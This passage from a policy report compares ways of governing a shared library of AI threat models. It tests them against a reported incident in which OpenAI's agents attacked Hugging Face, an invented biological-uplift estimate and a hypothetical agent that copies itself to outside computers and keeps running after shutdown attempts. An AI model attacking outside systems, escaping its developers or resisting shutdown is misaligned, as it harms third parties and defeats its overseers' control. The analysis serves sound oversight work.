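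SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot's response to the proposal, points out that NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor sells flights, and that SAFE has no comparable body. The draft limits government agencies to the role of "non-controlling observers" and gives companies no legal protection when they report their own failures. Nvidia's staff told Axios that companies want to share anyway, but that may change once a company has a serious accident to report.

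The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft.

SAFE would suit a federation because several libraries could draw on the same reports. MOSAIC, a group of AI security initiatives that includes the Cloud Security Alliance and the Center for Internet Security, chose to cooperate without a central authority. Its participants stay independent and coordinate through the software-sharing site GitHub. The founders said they preferred light coordination to more committees. However, they are concerned with fragmented security standards, and loose coordination is easier when participants don't have to agree on a number.

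### An urgent entry after a new kind of incident

The Hugging Face incident shows where each arrangement would have stalled. The key date is 20 July 2026, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

Under draft-and-approve, OpenAI was the obvious author because it held most of the evidence, but it also had the most to lose from a harsh entry. The public body could not have approved anything until someone sent it a draft. If OpenAI had waited for the outside reports of 26 August, the entry would have come at least 37 days after OpenAI discovered the incident. The draft might also have described the incident as a badly configured test, when the important fact for everyone else was that the agents attacked a real company. Under SAFE's draft, believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report," which is a good rule for this case. A public body would need the power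 to write a provisional entry itself if the companies missed a deadline of, say, ten days.

A nonprofit with split custody could have published something within a few days. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says Hugging Face, the victim, used an open-weight model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, so it alone had a good deal of evidence. But the entry would have stalled when the nonprofit tried to identify the actor and the goal, because it could not demand OpenAI's records. It could have stalled earlier if the government institute had insisted on checking every draft for secrets. That check makes sense for biological and nuclear entries. For others, the institute could have two days to object before the nonprofit publishes.

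Federated libraries would have been the fastest arrangement and the most confusing. On 17 July, one library's authors might have blamed human criminals with an AI agent, and another's might have blamed an AI system acting on its own. After 20 July, some would have corrected their entries and others might not have, so developers would have tested against different attackers.

The libraries could give each incident its own number, so readers could find every entry about it. CVE numbers would not have worked for this, because they are assigned to vulnerabilities. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, notes that when an AI model uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number.

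SAFE's deadlines might have helped all three arrangements. If they had run from 20 July, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due on 24 July and its preliminary public account on 19 August, a week before the actual reports. But this would have applied only if OpenAI had joined SAFE. Otherwise, SAFE could have learned only what Hugging Face saw as the affected party.

### A biological entry with classified evidence

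Suppose an entry describes a small group with little scientific training. Published research suggests that such groups have a 5% chance of getting past one difficult stage. Intelligence reports put the chance at 25%. An AI model raises the group's chance of getting past the remaining stages from 20% to 40%. These figures are invented, and the arithmetic treats the stages as independent.

| Evidence used | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Increase |
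|---|---|---|---|
| Published research only | 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| Intelligence included | 5% | 10% | 5 percentage points |

With a threshold of three percentage points, the model would be acceptable on the public evidence and dangerous on the secret evidence, even though the AI does the same thing in both rows and only the estimate of the difficult stage differs.

Draft-and-approve could go round in circles:

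1. The companies draft the entry with 5%, the only figure they have.
2. The public body knows that this is too low, provided that its country's intelligence agencies have told it. An EU body might never find out, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.
3. The public body rejects the draft but cannot explain why.
4. The companies send back the same figure with better references.

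The solution is for the public body to write that field itself. The three-step logic in *Public vs Private Bodies* leads to the same conclusion, because the information is sensitive and the potential harm to outsiders is very high.

Split custody handles this case more easily. The institute keeps the reports in its annex, and its specialists write a range they can release, such as 15% to 35%. The nonprofit publishes the range and labels it as the government's estimate. This fails if officials refuse to release even a range, or if a minister blocks it to avoid alarming the public. The nonprofit also can't check the range, so if the intelligence is wrong, it will publish the mistake under an official label that makes readers trust it more. Someone else with clearance, such as a legislature's auditor, should check the range too.

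In a federation, each government's library might use its own secret figure while a nonprofit's library stayed at 5%. A developer that wanted an easy test could choose the nonprofit's version and justify the choice by pointing out that it was the only one whose sources everyone could read. A common format could require each library to state whether classified evidence affects an estimate, but some governments would probably refuse to disclose even that.

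### A loss-of-control entry that leading firms dispute

Suppose a researcher proposes an entry and three leading companies object to it. In the entry, an AI agent that a company uses in its own research copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developers try to shut it down.

Some of their objections could be fair. The library's usual fields assume a human attacker who gets help from AI. Here the AI system is the actor, so there is no baseline without AI and no uplift to measure. The custodian would have to replace these fields with whether the agent could do this and whether it would. Paskov and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe evaluations as rough measures of how a model could behave and how it would. Outside testers can study whether an agent can copy itself, but much of the evidence on whether it would try during months of ordinary use is in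 the companies' own records.

| Step | Draft-and-approve | Split custody | Federated libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Stalls, because the companies have little reason to draft it | The researcher sends it to the nonprofit | A nonprofit's library accepts it; a consortium's does not |
| Getting evidence | The public body can demand records only if a law allows it | Companies can withhold their records | Each library uses what it can get |
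| Deciding | The public body can order a draft or write one | The nonprofit publishes the entry with the objections beside it | There is no common decision |
| Using the entry | Companies must test against it where the law says so | Companies may ignore it | Companies can use the library that left it out |

Draft-and-approve is strongest at the approval stage, provided that a law supports it. The companies could still weaken the entry while drafting it. For example, they might count only agents that survive for 30 days with no human help. A public body without technical staff could approve that condition without realising that hardly any test would run that long.

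The risk with split custody is that an entry will overstate the threat. Some of the nonprofit's donors may care about this threat more than any other, and the companies that could correct an exaggerated estimate may prefer not to hand over their records. The nonprofit could ask each company to show its records to an evaluator who already works inside it, and then publish the evaluator's conclusion. If the companies refused, the nonprofit should say so in the entry and keep a wide range for the estimate.

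The government institute may not help much, especially if it has been told, like the US centre, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks." A federation at least lets anyone see the disagreement by checking which library includes the threat, but it doesn't get anybody to run the test.

### Seven options against the five tests

The ratings below are judgements about a competent version of each option, based on the records of existing bodies where there are any. Nobody has tried any of the three arrangements on a library of AI threat models.

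| Option | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture | Access to information | Speed of revision | Secure funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Weak: companies choose the threats for their own products | Weak: the assessed companies govern it | Mixed: excellent on members' evidence, dependent on governments for secrets | Good: it can change an entry in weeks | Fair: members are rich, but each can threaten to leave |
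| Government institute | Good at home, weak abroad: only its own voters can remove the ministers in charge | Mixed: it sells no AI models, but ministers can interfere | Best: it can hold secrets and test unreleased models | Good, unless ministers stop publication | Fair: budgets can be large, but they change with governments |
| Standards body | Fairly good: countries vote and can appeal, though companies can send more experts | Mixed: no company has a veto, but industry can dominate committees | Weak: it has to share documents with many companies and countries | Weak: changing one number takes about six months by default | Good: it can rely on members' fees and sales of standards |
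| Independent nonprofit | Fair: it can be very open, but nobody elected it | Fairly good: it has no AI model to sell, though donors and former employers matter | Fair: it can keep hazardous material, but companies can refuse access | Best: its staff can act within days | Weak at first: donors can lose interest |
| Draft-and-approve | Good within its jurisdiction: an accountable body has the last word | Mixed: companies frame the threat before anyone else sees it | Good: the public body can combine companies' evidence with secrets | Fair: it is quick only when companies cooperate | Fairly good: it can combine fees and taxes |
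| Split custody | Fair: the main entries are open to challenge, but the public can't examine the annex | Good: neither companies nor ministers control the whole entry | Good: each tier belongs to a body that can hold it | Good for most fields, slower for those that rely on secrets | Fair: either half can survive for a while without the other |
| Federated libraries | Mixed: each group trusts its own library, but none speaks for everyone | Mixed: nobody can capture them all, but companies can pick the most lenient | Uneven: no library has everything | Best for a first version, poor for an agreed one | Fairly good: one closure leaves the others running, though they duplicate work |

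Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because a standards body's good funding does not make up for its slow revisions. How much each rating matters also depends on what people use the library for. A federation's disagreements do little harm if developers only use the library for ideas, but they matter a great deal if a regulator uses it to block models.

### Would everyone avoid the blame?

Dividing the work could give every body involved an excuse when something goes wrong. Suppose criminals use an AI agent to cut off a region's water, after the agent's underlying model passed a test based on the library. The developer could say it used the official entry, the approving body that it relied on the developer's evidence, and the intelligence agencies that they can't comment. All three may be telling the truth, and the people without water would still have nobody to hold responsible.

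This objection is strong against joint decisions but weaker against giving each field a single owner. Suppose the change log shows that the nonprofit set the baseline at 25%, that the developer submitted 200 test runs, and that the institute had ten days to correct the figure and sent nothing. An investigator would know to ask the nonprofit why it chose 25%, the developer whether it left out its most successful runs, and the institute what it knew at the time. A deadline with a default result also stops anyone from using delay to avoid responsibility. If the institute doesn't reply, the nonprofit's figure stands and the log shows that the institute didn't respond.

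A single custodian does not guarantee that anyone takes responsibility, either. A body that collects the evidence, sets the numbers and investigates its own failures can hide a mistake completely. When several bodies share the work, at least one usually has records that another would rather not publish.

The annex is an exception, because the public can't read its log. A legislative committee with clearance could examine the log and publish the name of the responsible body, though not the reasons. The public would still learn less than it does about the other fields, and this check depends on legislators being willing to press their own government.

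Too much blame can also undermine information sharing, which the Frontier Model Forum warns depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear the consequences. Safe-harbour rules can protect those who report an accident without protecting the owner of a field who ignores the report.

Responsibility is hardest to assign for missing entries, because no one has signed for them. Under draft-and-approve, the public body can answer for a gap because it has the power to order a draft. Under split custody, the nonprofit can answer for it, as long as its rules require it to publish a reason for every proposal it rejects. The objection succeeds against a federation, because each library's keeper can say that the threat belonged in another library. A regulator could solve this by naming one library that developers must use, but that library's keeper would then be the custodian.
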